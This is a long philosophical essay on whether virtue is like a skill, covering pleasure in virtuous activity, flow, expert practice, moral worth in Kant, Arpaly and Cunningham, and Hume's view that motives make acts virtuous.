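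In X.4 Aristotle compares pleasure with seeing and contrasts it with building. Building a temple is complete only when the temple is finished, whereas seeing is complete at every moment. Pleasure is complete in the same way, and it also completes the activity it belongs to, like the bloom of youth on people in their prime. Kenyon (2024), in *Philosophy at the Gymnasium*, follows James Warren in tracing this image to the glow of fit young men in Greek gymnasia. On Kenyon's reading, pleasure arises from excellent activity and strengthens it in return. This fits X.5, where Aristotle says that people who enjoy geometry, music or building become better at it. He adds that pleasure in one activity can hinder another, as when a man who loves the flute cannot follow an argument because someone is playing nearby.

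Each activity has its own pleasure, which people cannot get by other means. Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.3 that nobody can have the just man's pleasure without being just, or the musician's without being musical. This gives virtue and skill something in common, which should encourage defenders of skill accounts of virtue. But he also says that activities that differ in kind have pleasures that differ in kind, and that pleasure in a bad activity is itself bad. So the just man and the musician may both enjoy what they do but take different kinds of pleasure in it.

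### The boxer and the soldier

The claim in I.8 that virtuous actions are pleasant is hard to believe about courage. A soldier who holds his position with a spear wound in his thigh does not enjoy it, as Aristotle admits in III.9. He compares the soldier to a boxer, who finds the crown and the honours pleasant but takes so many painful blows that the small prize seems to have nothing pleasant about it. Wounds and death hurt the brave man too, and he does not want them, but he faces them because it is noble to do so. The more virtuous and happy he is, the more the prospect of death pains him, because he has more to live for and knows what he is losing. Aristotle concludes that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, except in so far as it reaches its end.

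This seems to contradict II.3, where a man who stands his ground but feels pain at it is a coward. The two passages are compatible if the brave man is pained by the prospect of dying but does not wish that he had run, while the coward is pained at having to stay.

The comparison with the boxer is of limited help, because a boxer gets his crown after the fight and can look forward to it while he is being hit, whereas a soldier who dies gets nothing afterwards. If courage has a pleasant end, the soldier must reach it by standing firm. His pain would then almost completely hide the pleasure, and one may doubt whether a pleasure that a man doesn't notice is a pleasure at all. It seems better to accept that I.8 is true of justice and generosity, the two virtues it names, but false of courage if it means that brave acts are enjoyable. The brave man is still like the just and the generous in that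 he would not rather be doing the opposite.

Even this weaker claim needs qualifying. According to *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, the Aristotelian view is that virtue requires people's motives to conform completely to their considered judgments. In an example of Stohr's, a company owner has to dismiss several employees to save the company from ruin. She is right to do it, but part of her wants to spare them. By the strict standard she is merely continent rather than virtuous, as Cornelius was when he grumbled over his cheque. Yet an owner who dismissed them cheerfully would surely be a worse person. Whether reluctance counts against someone depends on its source. Cornelius was reluctant because he was thinking of his holiday, while the owner is reluctant because she is thinking of her staff.

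### Absorbed in the work

Annas describes the virtuous person's pleasure as activity free of any contrary wish. She compares it to what the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi named "flow", the experience of being wholly absorbed in a demanding activity such as rock climbing or surgery. IAI's *Distraction, flow and the creative mind* lists nine features of flow, including clear goals, narrow concentration, a loss of self-consciousness and of the sense of time, and deep enjoyment. Annas thinks virtue has the structure of a practical skill, so she expects virtuous people to experience flow when they act well. She doesn't think flow rules out reflection, and she admits that most of us have only a dim idea of the experience because we are not very virtuous.

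The philosopher Lorraine Besser-Jones objected to this at a conference in December 2010, according to *The pleasures of virtue* (2011), a post on the blog Love of All Wisdom. Suppose someone runs through mud to return a wallet that a stranger dropped. The run is not absorbing, and its only point is to get the wallet back to its owner. A firefighter may experience flow, Besser-Jones said, but most just or kind acts are too mundane for it.

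Another speaker, Chenyang Li, replied that whether the run is pleasant depends on how one describes it. When he does philosophy he is also moving his mouth, and only the philosophy is pleasant. The run might be pleasant too if it is described as "helping someone". Besser-Jones answered that helping is then the goal, so the person runs for the sake of a result. The blog's author suggested asking whether the runner could still take pleasure in the run if he slipped in a puddle and missed the stranger. He doubted that he could, but thought that Confucius might have, since Confucius said that at seventy he could follow his heart without overstepping the line.

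A chess player can enjoy a game that she played well but lost. But something is wrong with a rescuer who fails to reach a drowning child and takes pleasure in how well she swam. It is easier to answer the question about the puddle cheerfully because only a wallet is at stake.

Arvanitis and Stichter (2022), in *Why being morally virtuous enhances well-being*, offer a way to avoid the dispute. They argue that virtuous behaviour rests on "integrated regulation", a term from self-determination theory, which is a psychological theory of motivation. It means doing something because it fits values that one has made fully one's own, even if the activity isn't enjoyable in itself. On this view, the person with the wallet can run willingly while hating the mud.

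Flow also poses a problem that Besser-Jones's example only hints at. Kenyon explains that people experience flow when an activity is right at the limit of what they can do. Returning a wallet is not at that limit for an honest person, and if it took all of a man's concentration, we would doubt his honesty. So with honesty, at least, flow should become rarer as people get better. Kindness is different, because telling a family that their father is dying can be as demanding as a climb. But a nurse absorbed in dressing a wound may not hear the next bell, and a pickpocket can be just as absorbed in stealing.

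The simpler idea that virtuous people feel no inner resistance avoids these difficulties, but many other people feel none either. Ruth, who has no emotions about her patients, has no reluctance to overcome. When Joan worked only for her wages, she may well have answered every bell without reluctance. Aristotle says in VII.9 that the self-indulgent man thinks he ought to pursue his pleasures, so he has no scruples to overcome. People who feel no resistance are doing what they want to do, but they may not want the right things.

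### Thirty violinists

It is not even clear that experts usually enjoy themselves in the way the comparison requires. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, asked thirty young violinists at the Music Academy of West Berlin to rate twelve musical and ten everyday activities from 0 to 10. The violinists rated how relevant each activity was to improving their playing, how much effort it took, and how enjoyable it was. They were to ignore the result when they rated enjoyment, since a person can enjoy having cleaned the house without enjoying the cleaning. These are some of the average ratings:

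| Activity | Relevance | Effort | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising alone | 9.82 | 8.00 | 7.23 |
| Performing solo | 9.03 | 9.80 | 7.28 |
| Playing alone for fun | 5.67 | 3.27 | 8.33 |
| Leisure | 6.30 | 3.00 | 8.93 |
| Household chores | 1.80 | 2.23 | 3.63 |
| Average of all 22 activities | 5.89 | 5.03 | 6.52 |

The 30 violinists rated practising alone as the most relevant activity, and 27 of them gave it their top rating. They found it hard work and moderately pleasant. Ericsson and colleagues hold that such practice is not inherently enjoyable and that people do it to improve. They call flow "almost antithetical" to the focused attention that practice requires.

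The violinists found practice a little more pleasant than the theory suggests. They rated its pleasure slightly above the average for all activities, although the difference was not statistically reliable, and about twice as high as that of housework. But they preferred playing for fun, which they thought improved their playing much less. The academy's professors had sorted the students by ability, and the future soloists rated the activities no differently from the future music teachers. So there is no sign here that the best violinists enjoyed practising most.

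(When Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study, they found that practice accounted for 26% of the differences in ability, not 48%, according to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019). This affects how much practice achieves, not how it feels.)

Solo performance, where one might expect the pleasure to come once the work is done, took more effort than anything else on the list. This agrees with the philosopher Barbara Montero, who draws on her own experience as a ballet dancer. Montero (2016) argues against the common belief that thinking about what one is doing spoils it. She rejects what she calls the "just-do-it principle", according to which experts at their best act without planning, monitoring, trying or effort, and any of these would get in their way. Metapsychology's *Thought in Action*, a review of her book, quotes the principle at length. Montero thinks that experts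 do all these things, and should.

Patti's *On Not Surrendering To "The Flow"* summarises an essay whose writer says that true experts only appear to surrender to flow, while they go on judging their own performance. The essayist cites a study of writing in which the most effortless performers were fifth-graders, who began within seconds of hearing a simple topic and wrote as fast as their pencils would go. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Thought in Action* complains that she relies mostly on anecdote and assertion, and that her claim is hard to test. The complaint is reasonable, though the violinists' ratings support her about effort. By contrast, Beautiful Minds' *Reclaiming Flow* reports a Swedish study in which Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues suggested that flow is a state of effortless attention that occurs in skilled performance. Both views may be right about different moments,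 since Kenyon thinks that even the best performers alternate between effortful practice and flow.

Montero's argument counts against describing virtue as flow, but not against saying that virtuous people act without inner resistance. A violinist can work very hard at a passage without having to overcome any reluctance. Similarly, Hilda may be exhausted after an hour with a grieving family and never have wished to be anywhere else.

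Inner resistance doesn't reduce skill, however. A boxer who dreads every fight and boxes only because he needs the money may still be the best in the world at his weight. Enjoyment probably helped him get there, if Aristotle is right that people improve faster at what they enjoy, but he can now do without it. But we would not call a man the most generous in the world if he dreaded every chance to be generous and gave only because he thought he had to.

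### Wanting the occasion

Experts often take pleasure in doing something well. Ericsson and colleagues mention a study of painters who could not make a living from their art and took other jobs. When they no longer had time to keep up their standard, they stopped painting completely because they could not accept painting less well. Suppose Hilda injures her back and can do only a small part of her old nursing work. If she stayed away because she couldn't bear to nurse below her best, we would suspect that she had cared mainly about nursing well. If she cares about the patients, she will probably come in and sit with them. She may also have enjoyed finding a difficult vein at the first attempt, as any good nurse might, but that was only part of her pleasure in the work.

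Mark Alfano's *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* suggests another way virtue and skill may differ. Alfano thinks generous and curious people can want the situations that call for their virtues, but people with real martial courage do not want to be in combat, even though they manage themselves well there. He sees this as a problem about how people learn. If virtues come from deliberate practice, a learner has to look for chances to practise, and someone who looked for battles would be more likely to develop a taste for combat, like the main character of the film *The Hurt Locker*.

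Games don't raise this problem, since nobody thinks worse of a tennis or chess player for wanting a match. Aristotle seems to share Alfano's view of soldiers. In III.7 he says that rash men wish for danger but draw back when it comes, whereas brave men are quiet beforehand and keen when they act. In X.7 he says that a man who made enemies of his friends in order to have battles would seem utterly murderous. He also suggests in III.9 that the best soldiers may be less brave men who have nothing else to live for and will sell their lives for trifling gains. So he can admire how a man fights without thinking him especially brave.

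Alfano's distinction does not cleanly separate virtues from skills, though. He counts generosity among the virtues that people can want to exercise, and a generous woman may indeed look forward to her friends' birthdays. But she would not be generous if she hoped that her neighbour would lose his job so that she could help him. Compassion is more like courage, because somebody has to suffer before anyone can show it.

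Some skills are also used on occasions that nobody should want. Imagine a lifeguard who has trained for years and, on a quiet afternoon, hopes that a swimmer will get into difficulties. He is a little callous, but he can still tow a swimmer to shore as well as before. The wish counts against him as a person, and perhaps as a lifeguard in Dougherty's sense of someone who fills a role well, but not against his skill. If a soldier hoped for a war in the same spirit, the wish would count against his courage, at least as Alfano and Aristotle understand it.

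People can be glad to act without being glad that action is needed. A surgeon who treats crash victims doesn't want crashes, but when one happens she may be very glad to be on duty. A chess player's enjoyment doesn't require this distinction, because there is usually nothing regrettable about a game of chess.

### Part of virtue, or a sign of it?

If pleasure means enjoying oneself at the time, it cannot be part of every virtue, because the brave soldier and the company owner are not enjoying themselves. Such enjoyment is also an uncertain sign of virtue. A man may enjoy giving a present because he loves his friend or because he loves being thanked, and we would have to know which before we could infer anything good about him from his pleasure.

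If pleasure means only having no wish to do otherwise, something like it is part of full virtue, provided we don't count the reluctance of people like the company owner. But experts, mercenaries and contented villains can have it too, so it doesn't distinguish virtue from skill.

*When Moral Pleasure Conflicts with Moral Sorrow* argues for a third view, that a virtuous person's pleasure and sorrow reflect the same values and that nobody can be virtuous without being able to feel moral pleasure. The company owner's sorrow at dismissing her staff and her delight if she could take them back would come from the same concern for them. The brave soldier may feel only pain as he holds his position, but if he cares about his city he would rejoice to learn that it was safe. This explains why Aristotle was nearly right in I.8. Caring about someone includes being glad when things go well for them as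 well as grieving when they go badly. So a person who could never be glad of the good that a kind act did would lack part of kindness, even if nobody could enjoy every kind act.

Skilled people can also be glad in this way, and good doctors usually are when their patients recover. But the money-minded surgeon need not be, and she operates just as well. Pleasure therefore separates virtue from skill because of what the virtuous person cares about. The demands for right motive and right emotion already concern this, so pleasure adds rather little to them.

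Joan may be reluctant in the corridor only because it is four in the morning and her feet hurt. We would learn more if she reached the man's bed, found that he was well and had rung the bell by accident, and felt only annoyance at having got up.

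## What is missing when a right act is done from self-interest or inclination?

Joan was right to go to the man's bed, whatever she felt when she got there. He would have been nursed just the same in the years when she came only for the wages. How much credit she deserves for one such visit is a separate question from what sort of person she is. Philosophers call this credit the moral worth of the act. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* defines it as the extent to which someone deserves moral praise or blame for an act, and distinguishes it from whether the act was a good thing to do. Suppose two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. The gifts are equally desirable, but the donors don't deserve equal praise.

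Arpaly thinks people with very different moral theories can accept this. John Stuart Mill, who judged acts by their consequences, held that the motive makes no difference to the morality of an act but a great difference to our opinion of the person. So a theory of moral worth can leave open what makes acts right, but it has to identify what Joan's earlier visits lacked. A skill account would then have to supply the same thing.

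### Kant's shopkeeper and his helper

The best-known examples come from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child. This is prudent where there is plenty of trade. His customers get honest treatment, but Kant thinks this gives us no reason to believe that he acts on principles of honesty. He charges fair prices to protect his business, not out of love for his customers.

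Kant holds that helping others out of sympathy has no true moral worth, even when duty requires the help. Some people, he says, are so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy, without any vanity or self-interest. When they help someone, they deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Kant then supposes that one of these people suffers a grief so absorbing that the distress of others no longer touches him, though he still has the means to help. He tears himself out of his numbness and helps solely because it is his duty. Kant says his help now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

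*Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons 1989) begins with some lines in which Schiller makes fun of this. A man who enjoys helping his friends worries that he isn't virtuous, and he is advised to try to despise them and then do his duty with aversion. Velleman compares a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with another who would love to short-change them and holds back only because morality forbids it. For Velleman, one of the most puzzling claims in the book is that doing one's duty has a special value when one doesn't want to do it.

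Kant claims less than Schiller's joke suggests. He doesn't say that sympathy spoils an act or that helpers ought to get rid of it. He says that some qualities make a good will's work easier, and he later wrote that people have a duty to use their sympathetic feelings in support of active benevolence. He also doesn't say that only reluctant people can have good motives. The grief in his example removes the man's sympathy so that readers can see duty working by itself, since Kant admits that the motive is much harder to make out when a person also wants to do what duty requires. What he does claim is that sympathy alone gives an act no moral worth, and that a cold man who helps from duty has a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him. (He is less clear about people whom duty and sympathy both move, who have become a problem of their own.)

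Kant gives his reason in the preface. When an act merely agrees with the moral law, the agreement is "only contingent and precarious", because a nonmoral motive will sometimes produce right acts but more often wrong ones. Horst imagines a sympathetic person hurrying to help an assassin who is struggling to dig a deep enough hole for the body. Kant's grieving man, who helps from duty, would presumably have asked first whether helping was right.

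An Aristotelian can accept this criticism of raw good nature and still think Kant is wrong about Hilda. She has learned over the years whom to worry about and when, and she would not have picked up a spade. If her concern for patients includes good judgment, it is not just luck that her concern agrees with her duty.

### A lucky shot and an honest price

Many philosophers who reject Kant's solution agree with him that people deserve credit for doing the right thing only if it was no accident that what they did was right.

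An act done from a good motive can still be right only by accident. Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, describes Leo, who goes to a charity gala because he believes it will raise money for homeless people. The organisers actually mean to embezzle the money, but going is still the right thing to do because Leo once promised to meet a colleague there, a promise he has forgotten. His motive is admirable, but he deserves no credit for doing the right thing, because his motive has no connection with what made the act right.

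The same distinction applies to skill. A beginner who shuts her eyes and hits the centre of the target has done what an Olympic archer does, but by luck. The archer is reliable and the beginner isn't. Profit is likewise an unreliable guide to fair dealing, but Arpaly shows that this can't be the whole explanation of why the shopkeeper's honesty is an accident. Suppose that an invisible hand made the profit motive lead reliably to right acts. The shopkeeper would hardly ever go wrong, yet his fair prices would still seem accidental, because he likes them for reasons unconnected with their being fair. In the same way, it is an accident when someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal ends up reading a great novel.

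Reliability isn't enough in archery either. If the organisers hid a magnet behind the target, the beginner would hit the centre every time but deserve no credit, because her ability would not explain the hits. In both archery and honest dealing, then, success has to come from the right thing in the person. In archery this is her ability, whether she shoots for love of the sport or for the prize money. The shopkeeper has the ability to set a fair price and uses it, so if his honesty is still an accident, the fault must lie in his motive.

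Lecture notes on Arpaly's paper at MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish two meanings of "no accident". It may be no accident that this motive led to the right act, or no accident that this person did the right thing. When a selfish man for once helps a stranger because she needs it, the first seems true but not the second. The second depends partly on what he would have done on other days, and philosophers disagree about whether that affects the credit he deserves for this act.

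### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Arpaly herself thinks people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't know that these reasons are moral ones. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who travels down the river with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. He accuses himself of weakness and gives up on being good.

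Arpaly would give Huck no credit if he were merely squeamish, or if Jim affected him the way large-eyed animals affect most people. But on her reading, weeks of talking to Jim have led Huck to see him as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He cannot turn Jim in largely because Jim is a person, which is also why turning him in would be wrong. Arpaly compares Huck to a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his friends.

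Arpaly explains blame in a similar way. Suppose Jeanne says something rude and hurts Joseph. If she comes from a place where nobody minds such language, the harm is an accident. If she is venting after a long day and doesn't care how he takes it, she is to blame, and she is more to blame if she enjoys hurting him.

Julia Markovits holds a similar view of credit. According to Cunningham, she argues that when right-making reasons move someone, "it is no coincidence that my motive issues in the right action." Cunningham thinks it can be a coincidence even then. His example is Lucy, who misses an unimportant meeting to take her children to school because she promised her partner that she would. Her promise both makes this right and moves her to do it. But Lucy also assumes that work meetings, however trivial, generally outrank promises to family, unless keeping the promise would make her happy.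 This morning it happens to, but if she had been less keen to see her children, the same way of thinking would have led her to go to the meeting.

Some defenders would give Lucy a little credit, but Cunningham gives her none, because her grasp of promising is so poor that she gets the answer right only by luck. This may be too severe, since she does value keeping her word. But the example shows that the right reason can move someone in a way that has little to do with how much that reason matters. *The Goals of Moral Worth* traces doubts about this kind of account partly to the idea that one fact can move people to the same act in several ways, not all of which deserve credit. The fact that a patient is frightened might move one nurse to sit with him because she wants him to feel safe, and another because she enjoys being needed.

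The account may also give credit too widely. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Borchert and Dewey argued in 2023 that it makes some acts of non-human animals praiseworthy, and that trying to exclude animals risks excluding people like Huck. A defender of the account could accept that some animals' acts are praiseworthy.

### Knowing that it is right, or trying to do right

Kant's followers hold that a person has to be moved by the rightness of the act. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, says that this takes both a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that the act is right.

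Another of Arpaly's examples shows an advantage of the demand for knowledge. Ron is an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim belongs to his own people. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he wants to do the right thing, and he leaves her alone because she is one of his people. His belief that this is right is true, yet nobody would praise him. Sliwa can explain why, because a true belief that rests on so bad a mistake is not knowledge.

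Huck is the obvious difficulty for Sliwa, because he doesn't even believe he is doing right. But Cunningham thinks critics have used the wrong version of Huck. The boy in the novel lets Miss Watson's property rights outweigh Jim's being a person, so his moral understanding is no better than Lucy's. Cunningham therefore invents a more reflective Huck, who concludes that morality forbids him to help Jim but that Jim's being a person matters more than morality does. This Huck gives every consideration its proper weight. His only mistake is to think the decisive one isn't a moral consideration, and it is hard to see why he should lose credit for what amounts to mislabelling it.

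Zoë Johnson King thinks moral credit requires less than knowledge that the act is right. On her view, as Cunningham reports it, people earn credit whenever they deliberately do the right thing. According to Arridge's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* (2025), she allows credit even to people who have little confidence that the act is right. This suits hard decisions. If a nurse isn't sure whether to tell a patient how ill he is, but tries to do right by him and succeeds, it would be mean to refuse her credit because she didn't know she had chosen correctly.

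Johnson King supports her view with the general principle that people do something of a certain kind accidentally if they have no idea that it is of that kind. Cunningham's counterexample is Johan, a painter who believes that only pictures of nature can be beautiful. He paints exquisite portraits but would deny that they are beautiful. Their beauty is not accidental, because it comes from his skill. Ron's case also poses a difficulty for Johnson King's view, since he is trying to do the right thing and does it.

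Jessica Isserow combines the two approaches. As Arridge reports, she treats acting for right-making reasons and acting because the act is right as each sufficient for moral worth, and neither as necessary. Huck can then earn credit for the first motive and Kant's grieving helper for the second, which is close to how people actually give praise. But if either motive is enough, she has to explain why Lucy and Ron don't get credit. One could require a better grasp of promises from Lucy and knowledge from Ron. Both approaches need some such addition, so neither motive is enough by itself to rule out doing the right thing by accident.

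### Knowing how to respond

Lucy seems to lack something very like a skill. Horst describes a chess player, Bobby, who takes his opponent's bishop whenever he can, even when doing so will lose him the game. In one game this is the right move, and the fact that he can take the bishop is part of what makes it right. He still deserves no credit, because he doesn't weigh that fact against the others, as a competent player would. Several philosophers have proposed that moral credit works the same way. Howard, for example, compares good moral agents to talented footballers, whose masterful play is not just luck.

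On Cunningham's version, people deserve credit when the reasons that make an act right move them to do it, and their response exercises their knowledge of how to respond to reasons of that type. These types include reasons that come from promises, other people's needs, and someone's being a person. The knowledge can be modest, just as people who know how to ride a bicycle may still fall off on rough ground. Lucy doesn't know how to respond to promises. The reflective Huck knows how to respond to Jim's being a person, although he misdescribes what he knows. So the account gives plausible answers in both of the cases that caused problems for rival accounts.

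Cunningham doesn't think this know-how is only a reliable tendency to get things right. For example, Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and runs upstairs to help. John is a masochist who is enjoying himself, so at first she has no reason to go. Another housemate, Tom, hears her coming and shoots John with a pellet gun as a joke, to make her right. John now needs help. Tom is always at home and always plays this sort of joke, so Daisy's tendency to help would have led her to a right act even if things had gone slightly differently. But she is still right by luck. Cunningham argues that people exercise know-how only when they succeed. A pianist who botches a fugue may know how to play it, but she isn't exercising that knowledge. On this principle, Daisy can't have been exercising know-how when she set off, because there was nothing yet for her to respond to, and Tom's shot didn't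 change why she was going upstairs.

All this makes moral credit resemble the credit for a skilled shot. A simpler example tests whether it also makes motive part of skill. Mary hears a neighbour cry for help and rushes round because the neighbour needs her. Steve, who lives across the street, also goes, but only because he wants people to see him doing the right thing. Cunningham says that Mary's act exercises her knowledge of how to respond to need and that Steve's doesn't. But Steve could be a retired paramedic who knows exactly what to do when someone cries out. He would then be using that knowledge just as a pianist uses hers when she plays for the fee. Cunningham can deny this only by saying that knowing how to respond to need includes going because of the need. That may be right, but the comparison with the pianist doesn't support it. Cunningham's account requires from the start that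 the right reasons move the person, so the requirement doesn't come from the idea of know-how.

Horst argues that no account modelled on chess or the piano could do better. He relies on the contrast between Jenny, who plays chess to impress Magnus, and Benny, who does right to impress Lucy (a different Lucy). Credit for skill can depend on a further motive like theirs, but moral credit can't. Horst considers three replies:

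1. A defender might say that moral skill earns credit only when the further motive is not a means to something else. Horst answers that this is arbitrary, because plumbers mend leaks for a living and nobody gives them less credit for a good repair.
2. Perhaps Benny isn't really responding to moral considerations at all. Horst agrees with the substance of this, but thinks it changes the meaning of "responding". Jenny really does respond to the position on the board, although only Magnus makes her care about it.
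3. Moral skill might be an unusual kind of skill that works without any further motive. Horst says that this gives up the comparison, since the skills we know from sports, arts and crafts all lack that feature.

The last reply is better than Horst allows if it is only about what to call a skill, since a philosopher can use the word for an ability that comes with its own motive. But then the comparison with chess explains why Lucy and Bobby go wrong and doesn't explain Benny's failing, which is the one the motivation objection is about.

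Horst proposes instead that credit comes from exercising a virtue, by which he means responding correctly to moral considerations without needing a separate motive to do so. He thinks belief is similar. A man who ignores the evidence because he prefers a comfortable opinion has failed as a thinker, whereas a chess player who loses on purpose has not shown a lack of skill. If Horst is right, people ought to respond correctly in belief as well as in morality, whether or not they have some further wish to.

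It is less clear what Horst should say about Kant's grieving man, who isn't moved by the needs of others until he thinks of his duty. If a concern for duty counts as a separate motive, he fails Horst's test along with Benny, which seems unfair to someone who helped a stranger despite his grief. Horst would do better to say that a concern for duty, unlike the wish to impress Lucy, is a way of caring about the things that make help right.

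### The rescuer who never gave it a thought

Arridge compares moral credit with skill differently, by asking whether good people have to think before they act. The chapter on this starts from the political scientist Kristen Renwick Monroe's interviews with a woman called Margot, who sheltered people fleeing the Nazis and worked with the Dutch resistance. The Gestapo arrested her six times. Monroe repeatedly asked her how she had decided to help, and pointed out that the work must have taken a lot of planning. Margot kept replying that she had never given it a thought.

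Margot's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that credit requires the thought "this is right", because she seems not to have had it. Arridge goes further and argues that her lack of deliberation adds to the moral worth of what she did. A learner driver has to think about every change of gear, while a good driver responds to the road without deliberating. People deliberate only when they feel unsure what to do. If their doubt is justified, the situation is beyond their ability, and if it isn't, they lack the confidence that their ability warrants. Either way they are not complete experts. Arridge holds that in any field people deserve the most credit when they act as a complete expert would, and finds no good reason to treat morality as an exception. So an act that depends on deliberation can't have the highest moral worth.

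Aled and Bryony each see their partner and a stranger drowning, and each can save only one. Bryony jumps in and saves her partner. Aled weighs the advantages of saving his partner, saving the stranger and saving neither, then saves his partner too. Most people would rather be married to Bryony, but this may be because of what Aled needed to deliberate about rather than because he deliberated at all. His partner would have had no complaint if he had stopped to work out which side of the pond had the weaker current.

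The philosopher Charlie Kurth objects that anxiety over a hard decision can itself be admirable. Someone choosing between the needs of refugees and the needs of their own family ought to feel how much is at stake. Arridge replies that Margot faced this choice without hesitating, and that we should trust her testimony over philosophers' intuitions. Arridge also points out that people can feel torn without being unsure, as when someone longs to go to a friend's party but knows they must stay in and work. The second reply is more convincing, because Margot's testimony, if she remembered accurately, shows only that an admirable person need not hesitate, not that she would have deserved less credit if she had.

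Arridge tests this by imagining a second rescuer, "Shmargot", who does everything that Margot did but has to weigh the risks each time and never finds it easier. Arridge calls her a hero but still ranks her acts below Margot's. Many readers will rank them the other way, or won't feel any difference. Arridge concedes that acts done from the thought of duty can have a kind of worth that Margot's lacked, and connects this with Kant's remark that a perfectly good will would not experience morality as a command. On that view moral worth, as Kant understood it, belongs only to beings who might have done otherwise, which would leave the most saintly people without any.

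Arridge defines experts as people who would do what their field recommends, for the reasons that support it, whenever there is most reason to, so they have the right motives by definition. A novice chef who cooks faultlessly because Gordon Ramsay is giving her instructions through an earpiece is no expert, since she is responding to his instructions and only he is responding to the food. This shows that an expert chef must respond to the food herself, but not that she must care whether anyone eats well. By the strict definition, a chess master who lets his grandson win is not a complete expert, which is hard to accept. The comparison with driving explains how Margot could act so fluently, but not why she cared about the people at her door, because a getaway driver can be just as fluent.

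### One good act

For Arridge, Margot needed great expertise only in responding to the reasons she faced, so she didn't have to be good in every way. A single act can have moral worth even if the person who does it is not virtuous at all, as when Crisp's miser pays a stranger's fare home.

Horst ties credit to virtue, so he has to explain how someone who seems to lack a virtue can deserve credit for a good act. He answers that virtue comes in degrees, as skill at chess does. A poor player who finds a good move because she saw what it would do has a little skill and deserves credit for the move. Likewise, a selfish man may have some weak responsiveness to other people's needs, which his concern for himself usually blocks. Horst admits that we may be reluctant to call such a man virtuous. Ali argues in *Manifestations of Virtue* that praiseworthy acts need not come from virtue. They come from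 motives that nobody can explain without mentioning the virtues. A miser who acts generously is moved for once as generous people often are. This description is simpler because it lets "virtue" keep meaning a settled trait.

A decent person can also do the right thing and deserve no credit for it. Leo may be the most conscientious man at the gala, but he kept his promise by luck. A series of good deeds doesn't guarantee credit either. Arpaly begins with Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who sews for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen after a long illness brought on by the end of an affair. She loses interest when the next lover arrives. Arpaly thinks that she was in love with the romance of morality. The problem is that the poor were never really what moved her. It isn't that her charity was brief, since the miser's was briefer.

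Moral worth therefore gives the motivation objection some support without settling it. A right act earns moral credit only if it is done from a certain kind of motive, whereas a good move or a successful operation earns its own kind of credit without one. Virtue requires more than moral worth does, because the motive has to last and the right feelings have to come with it. Suppose that one night, in the years when Joan worked only for her wages, she stayed two hours after her shift with a dying man because he was frightened, and told nobody. She was not a compassionate person, and the next day she would still have left for a better-paid office job. But that night she did what Hilda would have done, for the same reason.

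## Can good motives be what makes an act right?

Most people would say that it was right to sit with the dying man that night, and that Joan's reasons for staying affect only how much credit she deserves. Some philosophers hold instead that the motive behind an act is what makes it right, so Joan's visit was right because she made it for his sake, and the same visit made for wages might not have been. If they are correct, the motivation objection becomes much stronger. A defender of skill accounts could no longer say that the two nurses act equally well and differ only in why they do it, because their motives would help determine how well they act.

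### The neglectful father

David Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), argues that when we praise an act we are really praising the motive that produced it. We can't see motives directly, so we treat acts as signs of them, but "the external performance has no merit". In support, he notes that if we blame a man for not helping a friend, then learn that he wanted to help but something we didn't know about prevented him, we withdraw the blame and think as well of him as if he had helped.

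Hume infers that the wish to do the virtuous thing cannot be what originally makes an act virtuous:

1. An act is virtuous only because of a virtuous motive.
2. Suppose that this motive were a regard for the act's virtue.
3. Nobody can have a regard for an act's virtue unless the act is already virtuous.
4. So the act must already get its virtue from some motive.
5. That motive must therefore be something other than a regard for the act's virtue.

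Hume's example is a father who neglects his child. We blame him because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection, and Hume thinks that caring for children could not be a duty unless affection for them were a duty too. People can still act from duty alone. A man who feels no gratitude may do grateful things in the hope of acquiring the feeling, or to hide from himself that he lacks it. But on Hume's view he can do this only because people in general do act from gratitude. Similarly, Albus can write his cheque because it is the generous thing to do only if there are people like Minerva, who simply want to help.

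Honesty is harder for Hume to explain. Suppose a man must repay money he borrowed in secret. Self-interest can't make repayment virtuous, since it usually tempts him to keep the money. Nor can concern for the public, because the public has no stake in a secret loan and few people think about the public when they pay their debts. Nor can kindness to the lender, who may be his enemy or a miser who will never spend the money. Hume concludes that we have no natural motive for justice apart from a regard for justice itself, and that the only way to avoid circular reasoning is to trace this regard to education and human conventions. But he never says clearly which motive makes just acts virtuous, a gap that Cruise tries to fill in *Hume's Justice and the Problem of the Missing Motive*.

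A simpler way out is to reject the first premise, that good motives are what make acts right. The borrower owes the money whatever he feels, and he can repay it for that reason. This is circular only if the premise is true, and the loan is a good reason to doubt it. The father, too, is to blame partly because the child goes hungry. Hume may be right that our praise of people depends on their motives, but someone can accept that and still think acts are right for other reasons.

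In the nineteenth century, James Martineau's *Types of Ethical Theory* came closer to a full theory of right action based on motives. According to an 1885 review in The Spectator, Martineau held that we call an act wrong only when we are conscious of two competing "springs of action" and prefer the worse one. An act is right if it follows the higher one. In his view, none of the springs is evil in itself, so the main task of moral philosophy is to rank them.

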